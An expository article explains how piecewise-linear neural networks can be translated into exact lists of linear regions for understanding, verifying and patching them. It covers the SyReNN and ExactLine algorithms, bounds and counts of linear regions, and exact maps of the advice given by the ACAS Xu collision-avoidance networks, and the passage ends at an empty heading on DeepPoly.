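# Symbolic representations of neural networks for understanding, verifying and patching them

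## Piecewise-linear networks and the idea of a symbolic form

A symbolic representation of a neural network is a translation of the trained network into a form that people and software can handle with algebra or logic, such as a list of formulas, a decision diagram, an automaton or a short program. The network is already an exact description of the function it computes, but it consists of thousands or billions of numbers set by training, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network will respond to a particular input. Running it on test inputs reveals more, but only about those inputs, and most networks accept infinitely many. These limits are a reason to look for a better description when someone wants to see what a network does across a whole range of inputs, prove that it never does some particular thing there, or correct it there.

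*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) proposes a representation for understanding, verifying and patching neural networks. It applies to piecewise-linear networks, whose functions are made up of finitely many linear pieces, and it lists those pieces.

### Layers, neurons and ReLU

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. Each neuron in a layer produces one number in the new list. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving properties of networks, describes this computation in two steps. The neuron first multiplies each number from the preceding layer by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

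The first step is an affine function, which multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the products and a constant. (The papers often call this "linear".) Its graph is a straight line when there is one input and a plane when there are two. A stack of affine steps with nothing in between is itself an affine function. For example, doubling x and adding 1, then tripling the result, gives 6x + 3. The activation function keeps a deep network from reducing to a single affine function.

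The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on when its total, z, is positive and off otherwise. The graph of ReLU is straight except for a corner at zero. Image-recognition networks often also contain max-pooling layers, which divide their inputs into groups and pass on only the largest number in each. For a group of two numbers, a and b, the layer outputs a where a is larger and b where b is larger, so it is affine in each of those regions.

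A stack of such layers is still piecewise affine. Suppose the layers so far compute a single affine function on some flat-sided region of the input space. The next ReLU layer switches formulas only where the total of one of its neurons crosses zero. Inside the region, that total is an affine function of the network's input, so it crosses zero along a straight cut, which is a point if the input space is a line and a line if it is a plane. The layer has finitely many neurons, so these cuts divide the region into finitely many smaller flat-sided regions. On each of them, every neuron of the layer is on throughout or off throughout, so the layer copies some numbers and zeroes the rest. This operation is affine, and composing it with the earlier affine function gives another affine function. The same argument applies to max-pooling, except that the cuts fall where two numbers in a group are equal.

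Not every neuron adds a cut. In y = ReLU(4·ReLU(−3x − 1) + 2), the inner neuron switches at x = −1/3, but the outer one never switches, because its total is always at least 2. The function therefore has two pieces: −12x − 2 to the left of −1/3 and the constant 2 to the right. *SyReNN*, the 2021 paper by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur on the software that carries out the translation, uses this expression to illustrate that the pieces of a composition are not obvious even when the pieces of each layer are.

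A network of this kind is a piecewise-linear network. Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that ReLU networks can compute every continuous function with finitely many affine pieces, a result cited by Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. No finite list of affine pieces can exactly reproduce a function that curves. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of x², which is not affine on any interval. Networks with smooth activation functions are not piecewise-linear either, nor are the attention layers of large language models, which multiply together quantities computed from the input. But in 2021, Sotoudeh and colleagues classed as piecewise-linear nearly all the state-of-the-art image-recognition models that came with PyTorch, a widely used software library.

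### A network with three regions

The 2021 paper also contains a network small enough to translate by hand. It has one input x, three neurons and one output. The first layer computes the three totals x − 1, x and −x. ReLU acts on each, and the last layer multiplies the results by 1, −1 and −1 and adds them:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For inputs from −1 to 2, the first neuron switches at x = 1 and the second and third switch at x = 0, which divides the interval into three pieces. Left of 0, only the third neuron is on. It produces −x, and the last layer reverses the sign, so the output is x. Between 0 and 1, only the second neuron is on, and the output is −x. Beyond 1, the first and second neurons are on, and the output is (x − 1) − x, which is a constant −1.

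| Inputs | Neuron x − 1 | Neuron x | Neuron −x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | on | x |
| 0 to 1 | off | on | off | −x |
| 1 to 2 | on | on | off | −1 |

The graph climbs from −1 to 0, falls back to −1 and then runs flat.

The activation pattern records which neurons are on (1) and which are off (0). The rows of the table have the patterns 001, 010 and 110. The pattern fully determines the formula, because neurons that are off can be deleted and the others pass their totals on unchanged, so only affine steps remain. Stargalla and colleagues replace each ReLU layer with a matrix of ones and zeros, then obtain the formula by ordinary matrix multiplication.

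Three neurons allow eight patterns, but four of them never occur here. The second and third neurons cannot both be on, since x and −x cannot both be positive, and the first cannot be on without the second. One pattern missing from the table does occur, at the single input x = 0, where all three neurons are off. Whether that point counts as a region depends on the definition of a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, no two of them equivalent. Some authors count every activation pattern that occurs. Others leave out patterns that hold only on a point or another set with no thickness. Others ignore the neurons and look only at the function, so neighbouring areas with the same formula merge. One network with two inputs and six neurons has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition, so region counts from different papers are hard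 to compare.

The extra point makes no difference to the symbolic form. The formulas on both sides of x = 0 already give the right value there, and three linear regions are enough.

### The four conditions

The translation of the small network is the table without its middle columns, a list of pairs that each join a region to a formula:

(−1 ≤ x ≤ 0, x), (0 ≤ x ≤ 1, −x), (1 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1)

Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition of 2019 puts four conditions on such a list.

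1. The regions together cover the domain and overlap at most along their boundaries.
2. On each region, the formula gives the same output as the network.
3. Each region is a convex polytope, that is, a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents.
4. Each formula is affine.

The first two conditions ensure that the list is correct, but not that it is useful. A list with a single entry, the whole domain paired with the network itself, would satisfy both without helping the engineer. The fourth condition rules this out unless the network is already affine. The third keeps the shapes of the regions simple. Without it, a region could contain all the inputs that share a formula, however scattered, and working out which inputs belong to it would raise the original problem again. A finite list of corners completely describes a convex polytope, and standard algorithms can cut the polytope or intersect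 it with another.

The definition does not require the shortest possible list. If the region from −1 to 0 is split at its midpoint and both halves are given the formula x, the longer list is still a valid representation. The 2021 version of the definition keeps only the regions. This loses no real information, because the network's values at the corners of a region determine the formula there. In the example, x is the only affine formula that gives −1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 0.

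The domain can also be limited to part of the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur imagine a network that predicts cancer from a patient's age and the percentage of close relatives who died of it. Nobody needs the network's output for an age of 1,000 and a percentage of 110, and a doctor may care only about children under ten. Their 2019 paper goes further and limits each analysis to a flat two-dimensional polygon of inputs, called an input slice, even if the network has many more than two inputs. This keeps the list to a manageable length, but the list then holds no information about inputs outside the slice.

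### What the translation is for

A question about one complicated function becomes finitely many questions about affine functions, which we can answer with school algebra or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The small network is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose someone wants all inputs for which the output is below −0.5. The condition is x < −0.5 in the first region, −x < −0.5 in the second, and −1 < −0.5 in the third, which is always true. The solution is therefore −1 ≤ x < −0.5 and 0.5 < x ≤ 2. These endpoints are exact, whereas a plot of sampled points would give approximate ones and might miss a narrow interval altogether. For a network that chooses among several options, the same calculation gives the exact boundaries between the choices.

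Proving that something never happens is even easier, because an affine function on a convex polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners. The corners here are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the outputs there are −1, 0, −1 and −1, so four runs of the network are enough to prove that the output stays between −1 and 0 on the whole interval. Sotoudeh and colleagues state the general rule that if the permitted outputs form a convex polytope, it suffices to check the corners of every region.

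Correcting a network also uses the corners. Suppose the output must not drop below −0.8 for inputs between 0 and 1. The network violates this at the corner x = 1, where the output is −1. Changing the last-layer weight of the second neuron from −1 to −0.8 turns the formula −x into −0.8x, and both corners now meet the requirement. The first region keeps its formula because the second neuron is off there, but the third region's formula changes unintentionally from the constant −1 to 0.2x − 1. Changing a first-layer bias would be more awkward, because it would move the switching points and therefore the corners already checked. Methods for repairing real networks have to deal with both unwanted side effects and moving boundaries.

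All of this is exact in mathematics but slightly less so on a computer. In the notes to the public code, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, the developers warn that floating-point rounding can shift the computed corners a little. The problem is worst near inputs where many neurons are close to their switching points at once.

### ACAS Xu

Several experiments with this representation use the same family of networks, ACAS Xu, named after the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft on which researchers modelled them. The networks learned to imitate a table of scores, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The system's designers used dynamic programming, a method for finding good sequences of decisions, to score every possible advisory in every situation on a fine grid. The five advisories are "clear of conflict",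 a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. After thinning by a factor of 180, the table still held scores for 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues put the limit for older aircraft computers at roughly 120 megabytes.

They therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training got the scores about right but often changed the advice, because the best and second-best scores tend to be close. To correct this, they added a heavier penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other. A single large network needed 2.4 megabytes but ran fifty times slower than the table. The final design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the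 distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to one's own aircraft, and the two aircraft's speeds. Distance and direction together fix the intruder's position, so holding the other three inputs constant gives a two-dimensional slice that can serve as a map.

In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks produced slightly fewer near-collisions than the table (1.451 against 1.472 per ten thousand) and somewhat more reversals of advice. Julian and colleagues did not consider these results sufficient. The table stores scores only at grid points and uses the nearest grid point's score for anything in between, whereas a network computes a separate output at every point. Simulations cannot cover all of those points.

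The sources disagree about the size of the networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2019 paper gives five hidden layers (those between input and output) of 50 neurons each, or 250 in total. Katz and colleagues, who analysed the same family two years earlier, count six hidden layers and 300 neurons in total, and *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) also gives six layers of 50. The 2018 paper describes a variant with six layers of 45. Six layers of 50 is the most reliable figure for the networks in verification experiments, and the "five" is probably a mistake. The papers also differ on whether the highest or the lowest score wins, but this doesn't matter because reversing the signs in the last layer converts one convention into the other.

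These are research networks. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype, and a later safety analysis uses the same phrase in its title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). In 2018 Julian and colleagues described the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented. Each network has about 13,000 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards, but the networks remain a common test case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes runs on them.

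## Proofs and counts: how the representation is computed and how large it grows

The three-neuron network of the previous section is small enough to translate by eye. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers, and the inputs at which a neuron in the sixth layer switches depend on all the layers before it. Trying every activation pattern is infeasible, because a single layer of 50 neurons allows about a million billion. But most patterns never occur on a given input slice, and an algorithm can find the ones that do without checking the rest.

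### One layer at a time

The algorithm applies the previous section's argument about stacked layers. It starts with a list containing one region, the whole input slice, and updates the list layer by layer. An affine layer changes only the regions' formulas, and a ReLU layer splits every region in which one of the layer's neurons switches. After the last layer, the list represents the whole network.

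*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes this scheme for any sequence of piecewise-linear layers. The algorithm needs only the boundaries between a layer's linear pieces to split regions correctly. The SyReNN software has these boundaries built in for the common layer types. Sotoudeh and colleagues explain that a programmer adds another type by writing one routine that computes the layer and one that lists its boundaries.

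### Cutting a line

The simplest input slice is a line segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call their algorithm for this case ExactLine. They illustrate it with an invented network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium to charge on top of a baseline. The network has two neurons, with the totals

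−1.7 · age + income + 3  and  2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3

each followed by a ReLU. A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects the income to rise steadily to $50,000 by the age of 30, and wants to know how the network's answer will change over those ten years. The input slice is the segment from (20, 30) to (30, 50).

The totals are −1 and 4 at the start of the segment, and 2 and −2 at the end. Each total changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. The first total rises by 3 altogether and reaches zero after rising by 1, a third of the way along. The second falls by 6 and reaches zero after falling by 4, two thirds of the way along. In general, a total that goes from q to r crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the segment. If this fraction is below 0 or above 1, the neuron does not switch anywhere on the segment.

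| Position | Age | Income | Totals | Score, premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −1, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2, −2 | 2, 0 |

The four points in the table fully describe the result, because the outputs change at a constant rate between neighbouring points. The score stays at zero until the applicant is 23 years and four months old, then rises to 2. The premium falls from 4 to zero by the age of 26 years and eight months.

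For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the procedure inside each segment. Suppose the loan network had a second layer with a neuron that subtracts the premium from the score and adds 1. Its totals at the four points are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The sign changes only on the middle segment, where the total goes from −1 to 2, so the algorithm cuts that segment a third of the way along. The cut is four ninths of the way along the whole line, at an age of about 24.4 and an income of about $38,900. The algorithm uses only the network's values at the ends of each segment, so it never has to write out the formulas.

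Max-pooling layers need a variant that follows the line until another number in a group overtakes the largest one, cuts the line there, and continues. If a ReLU layer comes directly before or after the pooling layer, a combined version skips these cuts while the largest number is negative, because the output is zero either way.

### Cutting a polygon

On a two-dimensional slice, the regions are convex polygons. The algorithm stores each polygon as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order and processes a ReLU layer as follows.

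1. Take a polygon from the queue and compute the layer's totals at every corner.
2. Look for a neuron whose total is positive at one corner and negative at another. If there is none, the polygon needs no further cuts for this layer.
3. If there is one, walk round the corners and find the two edges along which its sign changes. Compute the crossing point on each edge, using the same fraction as on a line.
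4. Split the polygon along the straight cut between the two crossing points, and put both parts back in the queue.

For example, take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a neuron whose total is 2 − x − y. The totals at the corners are 2, −1 and −2. The sign changes at (2, 0), two thirds of the way along the edge from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and at (0, 2), halfway along the edge from (0, 4) to (0, 0). The cut between these points leaves a triangle, where the neuron is on, and a four-sided polygon, where it is off. If another neuron in the layer changes sign on either part, the algorithm cuts that part again.

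A straight cut through a convex polygon always crosses its boundary at exactly two points, either of which may be an existing corner. The process must end because the neuron that caused a split no longer changes sign within either part, and splitting a polygon cannot make any other neuron start doing so. Sotoudeh and colleagues use this argument to prove the algorithm correct.

A polygon can also be stored as a list of linear inequalities, one for each side, instead of as a list of corners. This makes cutting easy, since a cut adds one inequality to the list, but the other two operations take much more computation. Finding out whether a neuron changes sign on the polygon requires solving an optimization problem, whereas with corners it only requires checking a few signs. Passing the polygon through an affine layer is a matrix multiplication with corners, but with inequalities it usually requires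 eliminating variables, which can take a doubly exponential amount of computation. The polygons are flat, but after the first layer they lie in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, often hundreds or thousands.

Sotoudeh and colleagues measured the difference in speed on an ACAS Xu network. Passing a single polygon, represented as inequalities, through the first layer took more than 0.1 seconds. At that rate, they estimate, handling all the regions on one slice would take almost an hour, while the version that uses corners finished the whole network in 0.1 seconds. They also tried to find regions by using Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, to determine which neurons could be on together, which took over 0.3 seconds for one region. They did not optimize either alternative, so the exact ratio means little, but they doubt that any tuning would close a gap of four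 orders of magnitude.

### What has a symbolic representation

The scheme works for every piecewise-linear layer in any number of input dimensions, by the same argument the previous section gave for ReLU and max-pooling. Suppose the network so far computes the affine function F on a region. Each linear piece of the next layer is bounded by linear conditions on F(x), which are also linear conditions on x because F is affine. The inputs in the region that F maps into that piece therefore form a polytope, on which the layer applies a single affine formula.

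Sotoudeh and Thakur prove the theorem slightly differently. For each corner of the outputs in a piece, they choose one input that maps to it, then take the polytope that these inputs span. This can leave gaps when F flattens the region, because many inputs then share one output, as when a square is mapped onto a line segment. Collecting all the inputs, as above, avoids the gaps, and the theorem is still true. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional, batch-normalization, ReLU and max-pooling layers, and any network that applies them in sequence.

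Their proof that x² has no symbolic representation starts from the fact that any finite list of regions covering an interval must include a region that contains two different points a and b and their midpoint. If x² were affine on that region, its value at the midpoint would be the average of a² and b². The actual value is lower by (a − b)²/4, which is not zero because a and b are different.

A curved function can become linear when its inputs are restricted. For example, x₁² − x₂² is curved on the plane, but it equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so on the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 it reduces to x₁ + x₂. Such cases depend on a lucky choice of restriction, so they offer little help with networks that use smooth activation functions.

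### The corner rule

The previous section relied on the fact that checking the corners of a region is enough. More precisely, let F be an affine function, P a polytope, and Y a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Then F maps all of P into Y if and only if it maps every corner of P into Y.

One direction is immediate, since the corners belong to P. For the other direction, let v₁ to vₖ be the corners and take any point x in P. It is a weighted average of the corners,

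x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. An affine function has the form F(x) = Ax + b. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant b can be shared out among the corners in the same proportions, which gives

F(x) = λ₁F(v₁) + … + λₖF(vₖ).

So F(x) is a weighted average of points in Y, and a convex set contains every weighted average of its points.

Checking only the corners of a region is enough only if the function is affine there and the set of permitted outputs is convex. If the region contained a bend, the output at the bend could violate the requirement even though every corner satisfies it. The same can happen at an interior point if the set of permitted outputs is not convex. For example, the three-neuron network outputs 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. If the output must avoid the range from −0.6 to −0.4, both corners pass, but the output at x = 0.5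 is −0.5, which violates the requirement.

For a classifier, the outputs where the first score is highest form a convex set, but the outputs where either the first or the second score is highest do not. For example, the scores (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) both meet the second condition, while in their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), the third score is highest. Such a requirement needs further cuts along the boundaries between the choices.

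### How many regions there could be

The amount of computation depends on the number of regions. On a line, each neuron in a ReLU layer can cut each existing segment at most once, so a layer of d neurons turns one segment into at most d + 1. After l layers there are at most (d + 1)^l segments, which Sotoudeh and Thakur state as a bound of order d^l. For six layers of 50 neurons, the bound is 51⁶, or about 18 billion segments. For a fixed number of layers, the bound grows polynomially with layer width, whereas an earlier method that checked every on-off pattern of every layer had a bound of order (2^d)^l.

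Sotoudeh and colleagues give the worst case in two dimensions as exponential, assuming that every boundary splits every polygon in the queue. Straight lines cannot produce that many polygons, because by elementary geometry d lines divide a convex polygon into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 parts, which is 1,276 for 50 lines. The limit for l layers is this number to the power l, so the growth is exponential in the number of layers but, as in one dimension, only polynomial in their width.

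The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a construction by Telgarsky in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so 64 neurons produce more than a million. When they added a little random noise to the weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. Their explanation is that weight settings anywhere near the theoretical maximum are unstable, which suggests that random initialization and training will rarely find them.

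### How many regions there are

Hanin and Rolnick proved that before training, when a network's weights are random, the average number of regions on a line segment of fixed length is proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of the number of layers.

The intuition for their proof starts from a single neuron. Under any reasonable random initialization, its total before the bias is added changes at a moderate rate along the line, so it cannot swing over a large range many times. The neuron switches where this total crosses a threshold set by its bias. Since the bias is also random and spread over a range of values, the total crosses the threshold only a constant number of times on average. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of cuts, and these numbers add up across layers rather than multiplying.

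The theorem covers trained networks only if one assumes that the weights stay well-behaved, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training. Their networks had three hidden layers and learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. In each of six training runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. At initialization there was almost exactly one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying close to the number of neurons throughout 20 passes through the data. By then the networks classified 95 to 98 percent of test images correctly, so they had learned the task despite the low count.

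Sotoudeh and Thakur found more regions on lines through larger networks, but still far fewer than in the worst case. They studied three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "dog". A line from a black image to a test image crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 regions on average in the three networks. ExactLine often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

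The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports a second result by Hanin and Rolnick, from 2019. For N neurons in n dimensions, with N > n, the expected number of regions is at most of order (TN)^n / n!, where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. For a plane, this gives T²N²/2. Nobody has published T for the networks below, but setting it to 1 gives N²/2 as a rough yardstick.

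An extended version of the SyReNN paper, published by Sotoudeh and colleagues in 2023, gives counts to compare with this yardstick. They took one triangle per image collection, with three images as its corners and every blend of the three inside it, and translated seven trained networks on these triangles. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each triangle is a very thin slice of the input space. In the table, "9 × 200" means nine layers, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer.

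| Network | Neurons (N) | N²/2 | Regions counted | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 × 100 | 210 | 22,050 | 7,852 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 1,610 | 1,296,050 | 460,236 | 5.40 | 1.76 |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 4,500,000 | 665,990 | 78.27 | 3.70 |
| MNIST convolutional | 3,604 | 6,494,408 | 430,502 | 9.12 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10 4 × 100 | 410 | 84,050 | 37,682 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
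| CIFAR-10 9 × 200 | 1,810 | 1,638,050 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 4,500,000 | 295,888 | 19.60 | 1.92 |

All seven counts are between 7 and 93 percent of N²/2, whereas the worst-case bound for the eight hidden layers of the MNIST 9 × 200 network exceeds 10³⁴. A network with all its N neurons in a single hidden layer can have at most slightly more than N²/2 regions on a plane, so each of these deep networks had fewer regions than a one-layer network of the same size could have.

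The comparison is only a rough check. The constant T is unknown, the size of the triangle affects the count, and with one triangle per collection we can't tell how much the counts vary between slices. The number of neurons alone also predicts the count poorly, since the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has only a fifth as many regions as the one with 1,810 neurons.

The real counts are so far below the bounds for three reasons. First, the bounds assume that every neuron in a layer switches inside every region that reaches it. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that most ReLU neurons are stable in practice, meaning that they stay on or stay off, and stable neurons add no cuts. Second, the bounds must hold even for worst-case weights, such as those of the sawtooth. Third, many of the regions in a network's full input space never touch the slice. A particular network could still have a large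 count. Someone could deliberately build one with too many regions for the algorithm to handle, and the only way to be sure about a new network is to run the translation.

### Where the time goes

The two time columns come from different versions of the algorithm. The CPU version takes polygons from the queue one after another, as described above, and runs on many processor cores at once. The GPU version instead handles one neuron at a time. It computes the signs at the corners of all polygons at once, then finds every edge that the neuron's boundary crosses and every crossing point. Graphics processors are good at doing thousands of identical calculations in parallel, and the GPU version translated the MNIST 6 × 500 network 21 times faster. It was slower on the two smallest networks, probably because of the GPU's overhead. The reordered algorithm usually does badly on a CPU. It took 95 seconds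 on the convolutional network, compared with nine seconds for the queue version.

Most of the time in a single large translation can go to the layers that create no regions. The MNIST 6 × 500 network took 78 seconds on the CPU, and only 11 of those were spent splitting polygons. Most of the rest presumably went into multiplying the corners of hundreds of thousands of polygons by large weight matrices.

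In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported that ExactLine took more than an hour on networks for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, because those networks have very large max-pooling layers. Storing the activations for the thousands of points on one line also often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the software divides the line into sections when necessary and handles them separately.

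### More than two dimensions

Sotoudeh and colleagues also give a version of the algorithm for slices of any dimension. To cut a solid, it first cuts each of its faces, and to cut a face, it first cuts each of that face's edges. It then adds new faces along the cut to close off the two halves. They prove that this works, but report that it was too slow in higher dimensions when they tried it. The program must track which edges belong to which faces, which faces belong to which solids, and so on up through the dimensions. For a polygon, the order of the corners records all of this, since an edge joins each consecutive pair. They know of no equally compact way to store higher-dimensional polytopes.

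The main obstacle is the number of regions, which better bookkeeping would not reduce. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, the random-network formula with T set to 1 gives 45,000 regions on a plane and about 20 billion in the full five-dimensional input space. The number of corners also grows with dimension, from four for a square to 2⁷⁸⁴ for a box in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images.

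More recent theory confirms that the full problem is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved in 2025 that counting all the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This holds for all six definitions of a linear region that they compare. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network computes more than one affine piece is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. These results concern networks with any number of inputs. SyReNN can still be fast on a two-dimensional slice, where the number of regions grows only polynomially with the network's width if the number of layers is fixed.

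Researchers still work on methods for listing regions. Stargalla and colleagues mention one by Gaines and Bi (2026) that starts in one region and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has visited every region, and one by Masden (2025) that also records how the regions fit together. Lezeau and colleagues (2026) merge neighbouring polytopes on which the network computes the same formula, which gives fewer, larger regions that may not be convex. Other recent algorithms list regions only in a bounded part of the input space, as SyReNN does. All of these methods need at least one step for each region they write out, so they take billions of steps when there are billions of regions to list.

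### Smooth activations and rounding error

In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur planned to handle smooth activation functions such as tanh by bounding the curve above and below with straight lines. The result would be an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps others it cannot, so the representation would no longer be exact. Another option is to replace the curve with a similar piecewise-linear one before analysing the network, but this changes the network.

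Rounding shifts the computed corners slightly, even for networks that the theory covers. The effect would be worse if polygons were stored as inequalities, because a tiny error in the slope of a side grows with distance along it, and such errors can build up from layer to layer until the result is useless. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that the errors they saw on lines were small and unlikely to matter, but they give no measurements. The software's standard output is therefore not a strict proof.

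Sotoudeh and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to rewrite the program to use exact fractions throughout. This is possible because the algorithm only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, but computing with exact fractions is much slower. The second is to run the fast version first and then confirm its result with high-precision numbers. The third is to surround each polygon with a safety margin that is certain to contain the true polygon, as some other verifiers do. However, the margin turns the flat polygon into a very thin solid in a space of many dimensions, and the algorithm for polygons cannot process that solid in the next layer.

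## Exact maps of a collision-avoidance network's decisions

An engineer may want to know which inputs make an ACAS Xu network advise a strong left turn. The weakest precondition is the set of all inputs in a slice that the network maps into a chosen set of outputs, such as this advice. Any subset of it, even the empty set, is also a precondition, so only the largest one fully answers the engineer's question. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed in 2019 that the list of linear regions gives this largest set exactly, and they used the list to draw maps of the network's advice.

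### From regions to a map

An ACAS Xu network scores five advisories and selects the one with the highest score. It selects "strong left" where that advisory's score is higher than each of the other four. Inside one linear region, all five scores are affine functions of the position on the slice, so each of these four comparisons holds on one side of a straight line. The part of the region where all four hold is either a convex polygon or empty. The union of these polygons over all regions is the weakest precondition of "strong left". Repeating the procedure for the other advisories and giving each its own colour produces the map.

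A smaller network from the same paper makes the geometry easy to follow. It predicts whether an insect could live at a given spot, using two ground coordinates, x and y, and the height. The slice is a square of land at sea level, with x and y between 0 and 3. One of the four neurons stays off on the whole square. The score for "habitable" exceeds the score for "uninhabitable" by

3·ReLU(1 − x + y/4) + ReLU(x + y/2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(y − 1) − 1.

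The three active neurons divide the square into six regions. This margin is affine in each region, and a spot is habitable where the margin is positive.

| Neurons on | Margin | Habitable where |
|---|---|---|
| first | 2 − 3x + 0.75y | x < 0.67 + 0.25y |
| first, second | 1 − 2x + 1.25y | x < 0.5 + 0.625y |
| second | x + 0.5y − 2 | x > 2 − 0.5y |
| first, third | 4 − 3x − 1.25y | the whole region |
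| first, second, third | 3 − 2x − 0.75y | x < 1.5 − 0.375y |
| second, third | x − 1.5y | x > 1.5y |

One decision boundary starts at (0.67, 0), bends at (0.78, 0.44) and again at (1.125, 1), and leaves the square at (0.375, 3). Another runs from (2, 0) to (1.5, 1) and on to (3, 2). All three bends lie on borders between regions. Within a region the boundary is straight, because a nonconstant affine function equals zero along a straight line. At a border the formula changes, so the boundary can change direction, but it can't have a gap, because the formulas on both sides agree there. An uninhabitable strip divides the habitable land into two areas. A weakest precondition therefore need not be convex or even connected, although each piece of it is a convex polygon.

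The same holds in more dimensions, with flat pieces in place of line segments. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the decision boundary of a ReLU network as a union of such pieces, joined where regions meet. It attributes the difficulty of verification to the number of relevant regions and how their pieces fit together.

### The band and the pockets

For the ACAS Xu maps, Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the intruder's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. The network's own aircraft sits at the origin, each point is a possible position of the intruder, and the colour shows the advisory. Most of the map looks sensible. For example, the network outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and a strong right turn when it is close on the left.

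But the map contains a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, which would turn the aircraft towards the intruder. Small pockets of strong left and strong right turns appear inside areas of weak turns in the same direction. The border between strong left and strong right is off-centre, though one might expect it to run straight ahead of the aircraft. The band looks like the most serious oddity, since the advice in the pockets differs from what is expected only in the rate of turn.

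Researchers had previously drawn such pictures by running the network on a grid of sample points. In their paper on lines, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this approach with the exact one for a head-on encounter, varying only the distance to the intruder. The exact result showed a stretch of "strong left" in the middle of "weak left" that the sampled plot missed. They then overlaid many exact lines in a grid covering the area around the aircraft. This grid showed the band and the pockets, but a sampled plot of the area missed most of this behaviour.

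A finer grid would have caught this particular pocket, but nobody can know in advance how fine the grid must be. Three neurons are enough to build a spike of any width. The function

(ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)) / w

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0 and x = 2w, and it is zero everywhere else. For any fixed spacing between samples, a small enough w lets the spike fit between two of them. A limit on how fast the scores can change would help, because a clear winner at one sample would then also win nearby. Close to a decision boundary, however, the winner's lead shrinks to nothing, so some area around the boundary would stay undecided at any spacing.

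The map shows exactly what the network advises, but not what it should advise. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the behaviours "suspicious" because they contradict what a person would expect. They did not check whether the original score table gives the same advice in the band, or simulate encounters that start there. Some asymmetry may be deliberate. In a perfectly head-on encounter, left and right are equally good and the system has to pick one. Each of the 45 networks is also used after a particular previous advisory, and after a left turn, another left turn avoids a reversal. None of this makes a turn towards an intruder look safe, but the case against the band rests on human judgement rather than on the map.

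### A comparison with DeepPoly

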